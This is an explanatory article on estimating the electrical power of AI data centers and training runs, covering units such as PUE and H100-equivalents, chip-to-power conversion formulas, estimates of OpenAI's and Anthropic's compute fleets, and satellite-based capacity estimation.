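# Estimating the data center power that AI training and automated research require

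## Power, energy and the units used to measure AI compute

A data center is a building or campus that houses many computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. AI companies build and run their models in data centers full of specialized chips, and they often state the size of a project as the electrical power its data center can draw. By one estimate, a large AI research effort needs half a gigawatt. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts (MW), or a billion watts.

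A figure of half a gigawatt can describe quite different projects. It may cover the computers alone or the whole site, including cooling. It may be the site's maximum draw or its typical draw. The figure also needs a date, because newer chips do more computation on the same power. A lab may or may not count the machines that serve its customers as part of its research. These points have to be settled before anyone can judge the estimate, and most of them are questions about units.

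### Power and energy

Power is a rate, and energy is what accumulates when that rate continues over time. A 1,000-watt heater that runs for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour of energy. A site that draws half a gigawatt without interruption through the 8,760 hours of a year uses

0.5 GW × 8,760 hours = 4,380 gigawatt-hours = 4.38 terawatt-hours.

Power capacity is the greatest power a site can supply or draw, and builders have to size it for the peaks. Server load in AI data centers repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI data centers, puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site with half a gigawatt of capacity would therefore use about 2.6 to 3.5 terawatt-hours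 a year.

Dividing annual energy use by the hours in a year gives average power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* does this for Seattle, which uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year, and gets an average of 1 GW. Comparisons between data centers and cities can mislead because they tend to set a data center's maximum power against a city's average. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A data center with 1,000 MW of capacity draws 600 to 800 MW when it runs at 60–80% of capacity, which is no more than San Diego's average.

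### From the grid connection to the chip

Electricity reaches a data center at high voltage from the grid, or from on-site generators, which at AI data centers usually burn natural gas. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes how a substation then lowers the voltage and a distribution system divides the power between the computers, the cooling equipment and everything else. If the grid fails, batteries carry the load for the first couple of minutes, and then diesel generators take over. The computers' share goes to racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers. Each server contains AI chips as well as ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment, all of which use power. One standard AI rack from the chip designer Nvidia holds 72 AI chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in a data center that does no AI work, according to Epoch AI. The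 racks turn this electricity into heat, which takes more electricity to remove.

IT power and facility power both matter for estimates of data center power. IT power is the peak power of the servers, networking equipment and storage. Facility power is IT power plus cooling, conversion losses, lighting and whatever else the site runs. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. A site with 100 MW of IT power and 120 MW of facility power has a PUE of 1.2.

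Published PUE figures are usually annual averages, and they understate what a site needs at its peak because cooling uses the most power on hot summer days. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09. For peak power, Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.2 for very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other operators, unless there is evidence about the particular site. With those values, a site with 500 MW of facility power has 357 to 417 MW for its computers, and a site with 500 MW of IT power needs 600 to 700 MW in total.

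A chip's thermal design power (TDP) is its rated power draw under sustained heavy load. Nvidia's H100, which the industry uses as a yardstick, has a TDP of 700 watts. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips account for only about 40% of a facility's peak power, so dividing a site's power by the TDP of its chips greatly overestimates the number of chips.

It helps to know which point on the power path a figure describes. Grid connections and substations serve the whole facility, so their capacity indicates facility power. Satellite images show the number and size of the cooling units outside a building, which indicate how much heat the machines inside produce and therefore their IT power. A chip count gives IT power more reliably, but outsiders seldom have one. Backup generators used to be a fair guide to facility power, but the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than their peak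 load. For Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six sources that put each building's facility power between 139 and 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW.

### Measuring computation

"Compute" can mean either computation or the capacity to do it, and confusing the two causes the same trouble as confusing energy with power. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, so FLOP measure an amount of work. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a figure of around 10²⁶ FLOP for training a recent leading model. FLOP/s, or operations per second, is the rate at which a chip does that work. An H100 chip is rated at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a single H100 running at its full rated speed would need about 1,600 years for that training run.

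Data centers contain chips of many makes and ages, and analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e). The conversion divides a chip's rated speed by that of the H100, so a chip rated at 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s counts as about 2.5 H100e. Both speeds must refer to the same kind of arithmetic. Epoch AI compares 8-bit speeds because, as far as it knows, most leading training runs use 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheets normally print a speed that assumes "sparsity", a shortcut for skipping zeros, and this is double the speed that applies to most work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which also defines H100-equivalents by rated processing performance, describes the measure as most directly relevant to training, though still a strong proxy for running models.

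Chips do not reach their rated speed in practice, partly because they wait for data from memory or from one another. Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work for the model. At 40% utilization, an H100 delivers about 0.8 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s, and the 1,600 years at rated speed become 4,000. Utilization is different from the 60–80% of power capacity that a data center draws on average, because a chip can use most of its rated power while well under half of its rated speed goes into useful work.

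### What a lab uses its compute for

A training run is the computation that produces one model. Leading runs use a very large number of chips at once, and people usually mean these runs when they ask how much power an AI model needs.

Before and during a final training run, a lab's researchers use experiment compute to test ideas on smaller models, compare methods, and train models that they never release. Experiment compute is easy to underestimate. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research and development compute spending at each of three developers, OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

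Inference is the running of a trained model. One chatbot reply takes on the order of 10¹⁴ FLOP, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses as much compute as about a trillion replies. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, read and write more than a chatbot does, so each task takes correspondingly more compute. Inference is harder to classify in an automated research effort, a project in which AI agents do most of the research work. The agents' thinking is inference, technically the same activity as serving customers, but it counts as research compute, together with the experiments the agents run and sometimes the final training runs.

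A lab can move the same chips from one of these uses to another, so a site's power capacity is a poor guide to the size of any one project there. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2, a Memphis data center owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI: SpaceXAI itself, the coding-tool maker Cursor, and Anthropic, a competing AI developer.

### Why people count in gigawatts

Operators rarely publish the FLOP/s of their data centers, but they do disclose power, so Pilz and Heim called megawatts one of the most useful proxies for computing capacity. Permits and agreements with local authorities often include a power figure, and company announcements lead with one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, a goal that Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* examines. Anthropic told US policymakers that it expected frontier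 training to require 5 GW data centers in 2028, and the country as a whole to need at least 50 GW for AI.

Power is also often the scarce input. Ostrovsky describes AI companies that were held up by a lack of grid connections and got around it by installing gas turbines. How tightly power limits these companies is disputed. Electricity is cheap compared with the hardware it runs, as Ostrovsky also points out, so a company that can afford the chips can probably pay for the power. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion to build, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networking. Since the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over the years, gigawatts are also a rough measure of money. Half a gigawatt of IT power costs about $19 billion.

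Announced gigawatt figures need checking before use in a calculation, because many refer to facility power rather than IT power. The difference can shift the date of a milestone by months. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had 910 MW of IT power in March 2026. At a peak PUE of 1.2, that is already 1,090 MW of facility power, but the site's IT power did not pass a gigawatt until October.

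Other announcements refer to what a company plans to build eventually. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) estimates that half of the proposals above 100 MW will be built and half of those will reach their planned capacity, so that 25% of the planned power will be used. This figure seems to exclude power from sites that open smaller than planned, so it may be too low, but even if it were doubled, half of the announced power would not be used.

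### The largest sites, and what their power hides

Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data center in September 2026, with an estimated 946 MW of IT power. New Carlisle overtook it in the autumn with 1,037 MW, but Colossus 2 has since expanded and leads again, at 1,246 MW in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so the order of the top two is less certain than the size of either.

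Since mid-2024, the record power for a single site has doubled about every 10 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months. Epoch AI fitted this trend to only six records, starting with Google's 237 MW site at Papillion, Nebraska, in August 2024. Growth from that site to the current record of 1,246 MW implies a doubling time of 11 to 12 months, slightly slower than the fitted trend but within the interval. The record sites planned for 2028 have only about half the power that the trend predicts. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence of a slowdown because the sites are few and their dates uncertain.

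The five largest sites by power rank differently by computing capacity, as the latest figures show. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Data center | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
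| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Abilene has a fifth less power than New Carlisle but a quarter more computing capacity. This is because Amazon equips its AI data centers, including New Carlisle, with its own Trainium chips, which deliver less rated speed per watt than the chips at the other four sites.

The same effect works over time. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for power at one site doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity doubled every seven. Computing capacity therefore grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year and power by about 2.3, so each watt at the largest sites did roughly 40% more computation than a year before. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives the same rate, about 40% a year, for improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware in general. A handful of record-holding sites is too few to establish the rate this precisely,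 but efficiency is clearly rising.

The amount of compute implied by the half-gigawatt estimate depends heavily on the equipment. Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, had about 200,000 H100e on 278 MW of IT power in February 2025. Half a gigawatt of IT power would support about 360,000 H100e with the same equipment, or about 620,000 with the equipment now at Abilene.

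## Converting between chips and data center power

Scaling up from Colossus 1 or Abilene only works for a project that uses the same equipment. A more general method starts with the number of chips and adds the power of everything that supports them:

facility power = chips × server power per chip × IT overhead × PUE.

Server power per chip is the peak power of an AI server divided by the number of AI chips in it. IT overhead accounts for the computing equipment outside those servers, such as network switches and management computers. Without the last factor, PUE, the formula gives IT power.

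Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates how much computing capacity the leading developers use, puts IT overhead at 1.14. It puts server power at 1,833 watts for each GB200, a chip from the Blackwell generation that Nvidia began selling around the end of 2024. A cluster of 100,000 GB200s at a large cloud company with a PUE of 1.2 then needs

100,000 × 1,833 W × 1.14 × 1.2 = 251 MW.

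The cluster's servers use 183 MW, and its other computing equipment brings IT power to 209 MW. With a PUE of 1.4, the cluster needs 293 MW in total.

### Choosing the values

A chip's TDP is much lower than the server power per chip. The H100 has a TDP of 700 W, but Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight of them and draws up to 10,200 W, or 1,275 W per chip. The standard GB200 rack holds 72 chips and draws about 132 kW, or 1,833 W per chip. Server power per chip is 1.82 times TDP for the H100 but 1.53 times for the GB200, so a multiplier from one generation does not apply to the next.

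Chip counts can also be off by a factor of two, because "GB200" can mean either a module or one of the two processors in it. Nvidia uses the name for the module, so a standard rack has 36 GB200 modules but 72 processors. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources that mention 50,000 GB200 chips usually mean 50,000 single processors. "GB200" also means a single processor here, and the 1,833 W figure is per processor.

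For chips from other makers, Epoch AI multiplies TDP by 1.74 to get IT power, which is the product of the GB200's factor of 1.53 and the IT overhead of 1.14. The equivalent factor for the H100 is 2.08, so 1.74 could easily be off by a fifth for a chip with a different kind of server. Amazon has not published power specifications for its Trainium2, so Epoch AI estimates 871 W of IT power per chip from its research on Amazon's data centers, and labels the figure uncertain.

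The IT overhead of 1.14 comes from Nvidia's reference design for a large GB200 cluster and from conversations with experts. Actual clusters have more or less networking and storage than the reference design, and Epoch AI varies the factor from 1.00 to 1.35 when it models OpenAI's chips. For 100,000 GB200s, this gives a range of 183 to 247 MW of IT power. People argue more about PUE, but choosing 1.2 or 1.4 for it changes the power estimate less than varying the IT overhead across this range.

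Epoch AI got its PUE of 1.4 by averaging Uptime Institute's figure of 1.44 for sites above 30 MW and the research firm SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.35 for AI data centers with Nvidia chips. Cooling design affects PUE, since air cooling tends to need more power than evaporating water. For a site with an unknown operator, 1.3 is a sensible middle value, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives it as the typical ratio of facility power to IT power. With a PUE of 1.4, each watt of GB200 chip power requires 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44 watts at the site, and each watt of H100 chip power requires 2.9.

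An independent calculation gives similar results. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the power needs of a hypothetical $100 billion data center that spends 70% of its budget on GB200 racks. That 70% buys about 23,300 racks with 1.67 million chips, which need 3 GW at 130 kW per rack. The paper adds a fifth for storage and networking, which brings IT power to 3.6 GW, then applies the PUE values that Microsoft reports, mainly 1.15 to 1.3, to get a total of 4.16 to 4.71 GW. Epoch AI's values give 3.5 GW of IT power for the same chips, and 4.2 to 4.9 GW for the facility. But both calculations start from the rated power of the same rack, so their agreement supports the overheads but is little evidence of what the racks draw in practice.

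### How many chips half a gigawatt supports

The number of chips a site can support is its IT power divided by the IT power per chip. An H100 needs 1,275 × 1.14 = 1,453 W, so half a gigawatt of IT power supports about 344,000 H100s. A GB200 needs 2,090 W, so the same power supports 239,000 GB200s. But each GB200 has 2.53 times the rated 8-bit speed of an H100, so those 239,000 chips are equivalent to about 605,000 H100e.

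If the half gigawatt is facility power, the computers get 417 MW at a PUE of 1.2, enough for 287,000 H100s or 199,000 GB200s. At 1.4 they get 357 MW, enough for 246,000 H100s or 171,000 GB200s. The table gives the results in H100e and adds Trainium2 and the GB300, a later Blackwell chip with a server power of 1,944 W.

| Chip | IT power per chip (W) | H100e per chip | H100e per MW of IT power | H100e from 500 MW of IT power | H100e from 500 MW of facility power, PUE 1.2 | H100e from 500 MW of facility power, PUE 1.4 |
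|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,453 | 1.00 | 688 | 344,000 | 287,000 | 246,000 |
| Trainium2 | 871 | 0.66 | 754 | 377,000 | 314,000 | 269,000 |
| GB300 | 2,216 | 2.53 | 1,142 | 571,000 | 476,000 | 408,000 |
| GB200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 1,211 | 605,000 | 504,000 | 432,000 |

Half a gigawatt can therefore power between 246,000 and 605,000 H100e, depending on which of the equipment that companies run today is used. Dividing 500 MW by the H100's TDP would give 714,000 chips, which is above that range. Epoch AI estimates that recent generations of TPUs, the chips Google designs, average about 1,009 H100e per megawatt, between the H100 and the Blackwell chips.

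The GB300 provides fewer H100e per megawatt than the GB200 in this table because it has the same 8-bit speed and uses more power. Buyers still have good reasons to want it. Nvidia cites tests in which GB300 systems, with improved software, ran the model DeepSeek-R1 with up to 50 times the output per megawatt of Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. The GB300 provides only 1.7 times as many H100e per megawatt as the H100. Although the 50-fold gain is a vendor's best case, the gap is so wide that H100e per megawatt must greatly understate the progress in running models. That measure is a better guide to training. The table omits Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, because Epoch AI's list of server power covers only chips that were in use by the end of 2025.

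SpaceX has disclosed both chips and power for its Memphis sites, which allows a rough test of the formula. It reported 1.0 GW for Colossus 1 and 2 together at the end of March 2026. By Epoch AI's count, Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 Blackwell chips, and Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, plus 110,000 GB300s that came online by April. If all these chips were running, the formula gives 827 MW of IT power, and 990 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2.

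The facility figure matches almost exactly, but SpaceX described the gigawatt as "compute power", which sounds more like IT power. If it is IT power, the formula's estimate is 17% too low and would need an IT overhead of 1.38 to match. SpaceX may also have included spare capacity. The formula seems to be right to within about a fifth, but testing it more precisely would require knowing what SpaceX counted.

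### Reading OpenAI's gigawatts back into chips

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it uses had 0.2 GW of power capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW at the end of 2024, and it estimated that they would have 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. It has not published how many chips this capacity corresponds to, so Epoch AI estimated the number.

Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the 1.9 GW refers to IT power, which technology companies quote more often, and a 10% chance that it refers to facility power. In the second case, Epoch AI divides the figure by a PUE of between 1.1 and 1.7. It also allows for up to 50 MW of rounding in either direction and for the chance that OpenAI's total is wrong, leaning slightly toward a higher true figure. Its central estimate is 1,950 MW of IT power, and it thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value is between 1,441 and 2,291 MW.

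The next step divides this power among generations of chips. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips and rents them on multi-year contracts, so it still has the chips it added in one year the next. Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips added each year follows the mix of Nvidia's sales, with a delay of about one quarter for installation. Suppose Nvidia sells equal numbers of two chips in a year, one that needs 1,500 W of IT power and one that needs 1,000 W. The first accounts for 60% of the total power of the chips sold. If OpenAI adds 100 MW that year, the model assigns 60 MW to the first chip and 40 MW to the second, which is 40,000 of each.

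By the end of 2025, this method gives about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip. A fleet with that mix has

(1.48 × 1.00 + 1 × 2.53) ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 W + 1 × 2,090 W) = 945 H100e per MW,

and 1,900 MW at that rate comes to 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model also includes older A100 chips and all the uncertain inputs. Its central estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The mix of chips matters a great deal here. If OpenAI had only H100s, 1.9 GW would support 1.3 million H100e, and if it had only GB200s, 2.3 million.

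The estimates for all three years appear below. The 2023 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which used the same method.

| End of year | Disclosed power (GW) | Estimated capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | about 100,000 | about 500 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 384,000 | 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,740,000 | 916 |

OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold in two years and its computing capacity about 17-fold. The 500 H100e per megawatt in 2023 is below what H100s alone would provide, because much of the fleet was still A100s. The 2023 row is also the least precise, because rounding to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt can shift 0.2 GW by a quarter but 1.9 GW by less than 3%.

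### Checking the result against spending

Cloud spending provides a second way to estimate the number of chips. Dividing a year's spending by the hourly rental price of an H100e and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the number of H100e. To estimate the number at year-end, the annual bill must first be converted to a year-end spending rate, because a fast-growing company spends much more in December than in January. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. From these figures and rental prices at the time, Epoch AI estimates 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

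This is within 6% of the estimate from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power, though their intervals overlap. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed year-end power directly, and the spending method needs more assumptions about prices and growth within the year.

The spending check also helps determine whether OpenAI's 1.9 GW is IT power or facility power. Epoch AI calculates that if it were facility power, the fleet would come to just over a million H100e, which is around the bottom of the interval estimated from spending. This is evidence that the figure is IT power, and it doesn't depend on which of the two technology companies usually quote.

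Neither method seems to count the computers that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud service. Including them could add around 25% to OpenAI's total, and Epoch AI gives 50% as an upper bound. OpenAI cannot reassign those computers to research, so it makes sense to leave them out of an estimate of research capacity.

### Anthropic's mixed fleet

Epoch AI had to base its estimate for Anthropic on a figure from OpenAI. In an April 2026 memo, OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI argued in the memo that its infrastructure gave it a structural lead, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small, and Epoch AI uses a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. The low end also covers most of the risk that 1.4 GW was facility power.

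Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's, so Nvidia's sales mix is not enough to convert the power. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 accounted for 52% of Anthropic's IT power, mostly because of the huge Amazon campus at New Carlisle. It treats everything else as a single group with 977 H100e per megawatt, since Nvidia's chips and Google's have similar efficiency on average. The blend is

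0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977 = 861 H100e per MW,

or 865 in the full model. With a central estimate of 1,377 MW, Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. It had roughly 71% of OpenAI's power but only 68% of its computing capacity, both by Epoch AI's central estimates, which are 1,950 MW and 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI.

Raising the share of Trainium2 from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. The estimate depends far more on the total power, which comes from the memo.

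Some evidence supports the memo. New Carlisle had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic was probably the main user of another Amazon site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e. These two sites would account for more than half of the 1.19 million. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips, which would need at least 870 MW at 871 W each. Epoch AI's central estimate implies about 820,000 such chips four months earlier. The two numbers are consistent if Anthropic kept adding chips over the winter, as it probably did.

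Anthropic's estimated power matches its cloud spending less closely. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, but the memo put its power at 74% of what OpenAI disclosed. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year. Its chips may also have been cheaper, because Amazon's and Google's designs cost less to rent than Nvidia's, or the two companies may account for computing costs differently. Epoch AI does not choose among these explanations. Its estimate for Anthropic deserves less confidence than its estimate for OpenAI, where power and spending agree.

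For the end of 2024, Epoch AI had no power figure for Anthropic at all and used spending alone. It estimated a year-end spending rate of $3.58 billion a year and a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) = about 209,000 H100e.

The same calculation is much harder for 2026 because prices now vary widely. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. In a survey from August 2025, three-year rentals cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. But Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, probably Blackwells worth about 280,000 H100e, which works out to $4.50 per H100e-hour.

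At $1.50 an hour, $40 billion a year pays for 3 million H100e, and at $4.50 it pays for 1 million. The 1 million figure is very unlikely to be right, because it is less than Anthropic seems to have had at the end of 2025, and the company has since rented all of Colossus 1. Anthropic's average price must be well below $4.50, but the bill alone is not enough to work out how far below.

The range of chips has also grown. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic's filing for its share sale lists AMD chips alongside those from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. Chip announcements can occasionally help in estimating power per chip. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* mentions up to one million TPUs and "well over a gigawatt" of capacity in 2026. If both figures cover the same chips, each TPU needs more than 1,000 W,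 though it is unclear from the announcement whether the gigawatt is IT power or facility power.

Epoch AI mentions outside forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. With its 2025 mix of chips, Anthropic would get about 4.3 million H100e from 5 GW, and $40 billion a year would cover that many only if each H100e cost about $1.05 an hour. For the forecast to be right, Anthropic would have to spend much more in the fourth quarter or pay lower prices than those in the 2025 survey.

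For a lab inside a larger company, the hardest quantity to estimate is the share of the company's chips that the lab uses. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 3.4 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 and that Google DeepMind used between 32% and 67% of them. The resulting estimate for DeepMind is 1.58 million H100e, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million that even an exact figure for Google's power capacity would hardly narrow.

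### Estimating power from outside

When a company discloses neither chips nor power, an analyst can study satellite images of the site. Large AI data centers are hard to hide because rows of cooling units with fans stand on the roof or around the building. Backup generators and a substation help distinguish a data center from a warehouse. Epoch AI follows construction with free, low-resolution images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, and buys sharper images, with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, to count the fans.

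To get from fans to cooling capacity, Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It then calculates

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

A site's cooling capacity is somewhat larger than its IT power because it must also remove heat from power supplies and lights.

In one case, a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's model closely mat ​ches the cooling capacity implied by a permit. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling capacity from these measurements. The permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, a flow of three gallons per minute carries away 4,396 W of heat, so the permit implies a capacity of 211.7 MW.

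In the United States, a data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit lists their number and size. If the site burns gas for its main power supply, the application often includes blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. A company may build later or smaller than it planned, so Epoch AI checks permits against recent images. Companies sometimes publish such details themselves. Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene, gave the site's power capacity and number of chips in its 2024 impact report.

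The method has had only a few real tests. Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its model was nearly exact in both. At other sites, it could compare the model with a different estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, and the model's predictions were 77% to 118% of that estimate. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because its largest error was initially higher and Epoch AI then tuned it partly on the same data. Product specifications suggest that actual capacity could be twice or half the prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI therefore seems wise to use a general margin for IT power, a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, that is wider than the errors it has seen.

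Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and got 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. The cooling model also does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. SemiAnalysis describes Amazon's AI buildings as air-cooled and identical in design to its ordinary cloud data centers of five years ago. The method is therefore weakest at some of the sites that matter most for Anthropic. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images to estimate capacity building by building, but it sells its results, so the public cannot easily compare them with Epoch AI's.

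Even good measurements of what has been built at a site do not reliably predict when the rest will open. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five American sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. It expected New Carlisle to pass 1 GW in January 2026, and the site had done so by March. It expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW in February, but the 220,000 Blackwell chips there in April would have needed at most about 660 MW, even with a PUE of 1.4. It expected Meta's Prometheus to pass 1 GW in May, but the site's current 676 MW of IT power implies 811 to 946 MW of facility power, so it still has not reached that level.

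Estimating a data center's computing capacity from outside also requires a guess about which chips it contains. If Epoch AI has no direct evidence, it looks at which chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025 uses Blackwell chips. This guess can matter more than the power measurement. Mistaking a building full of H100s for one full of GB200s would overstate its computing capacity by 76%, even if the power measurement were exactly right.

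## Working out the power a training run needs

Developers and analysts usually state the size of a training run in FLOP, so an estimate of its power has to start by finding the number of chips. That number depends on how much useful work each chip can do before the run has to finish:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP/s × utilization × seconds).

Multiplying the number of chips by the IT power per chip gives the IT power of the run.

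Grok 4, which SpaceXAI (then called xAI) released in mid-2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI still listed it in mid-2026 as the largest known training run. Suppose a developer wants to do a run of that size on H100s in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 has a rated speed of 989 teraFLOP/s (989 × 10¹² FLOP/s), half its 8-bit speed. At 40% utilization, each chip does

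989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 3.42 × 10²¹ FLOP

over the 100 days, so the run needs about 146,000 chips. At 1,453 W per chip, they need 213 MW of IT power, or 255 MW of facility power with a PUE of 1.2.

The formula can be checked against Grok 4's predecessor, Grok 3, which took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and perhaps 120 days to train. The formula gives 98,000 H100s, 142 MW of IT power and 170 MW of facility power. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and the energy research institute EPRI, reports that xAI used at least 100,000 H100s in a data center with a peak capacity of about 150 MW. The agreement is good, but the check may be partly circular because Epoch AI often calculates a model's FLOP from its chips and training time.

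### Where the FLOP figure comes from

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main ways to find the total. An analyst who knows a model's design can count the operations. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a model does about two operations per parameter, the parameters being the adjustable numbers inside it. Learning from the token takes about four more. This gives

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data.

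Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count toward the training compute. Training a model with a trillion active parameters for one pass over 83 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × 8.3 × 10¹³ = 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as the run above.

The other way to estimate a training run's total operations is to multiply the chip time it used by the chip's rated speed and utilization. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by a V100, an older Nvidia chip rated at 125 teraFLOP/s. At an assumed utilization of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because this method usually requires a guess at utilization, which is typically 30–50% for large runs.

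If a developer discloses too little for either method, an analyst can compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute is known, but this gives only a rough estimate. Even the FLOP figures that Epoch AI labels "confident" can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and those it labels "speculative", including GPT-4's, can be wrong by a factor of 31. Because power is proportional to FLOP, a factor-of-three uncertainty turns an estimate of 213 MW into a range of 71 to 638 MW.

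### Changing one assumption at a time

The table starts from the 100-day run on H100s and changes one assumption per row, except in the last row, which combines three changes.

| Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Chips | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days, H100, 16-bit, 40% utilization | 146,000 | 213 |
| 50 days | 293,000 | 425 |
| 200 days | 73,000 | 106 |
| 30% utilization | 195,000 | 283 |
| 50% utilization | 117,000 | 170 |
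| 8-bit numbers | 73,000 | 106 |
| GB200 chips | 58,000 | 121 |
| GB200 chips, 8-bit numbers, 200 days | 14,000 | 30 |

Spreading the same computation over a longer run reduces the power needed but not the energy. At full power, the first three runs each use about 510 gigawatt-hours. Better chips and shorter number formats reduce both power and energy.

The 8-bit row is a best case. EPRI doubts that developers get the full doubling of speed, since lower precision can make training less effective or reduce utilization. If switching to 8-bit lowered utilization from 40% to 30%, the run would need 142 MW instead of 106 MW. The GB200 has 2.53 times the H100's rated speed and needs 1.44 times the power, so using it instead of the H100 reduces the run's power by 43%.

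The same steps convert a power figure back into computation. Half a gigawatt of IT power supports 344,000 H100s, which would do 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization. The same power would support enough GB200s to do 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 8-bit numbers. Half a gigawatt is therefore enough for a run two to eight times the size of Grok 4's, depending on the chips and number format.

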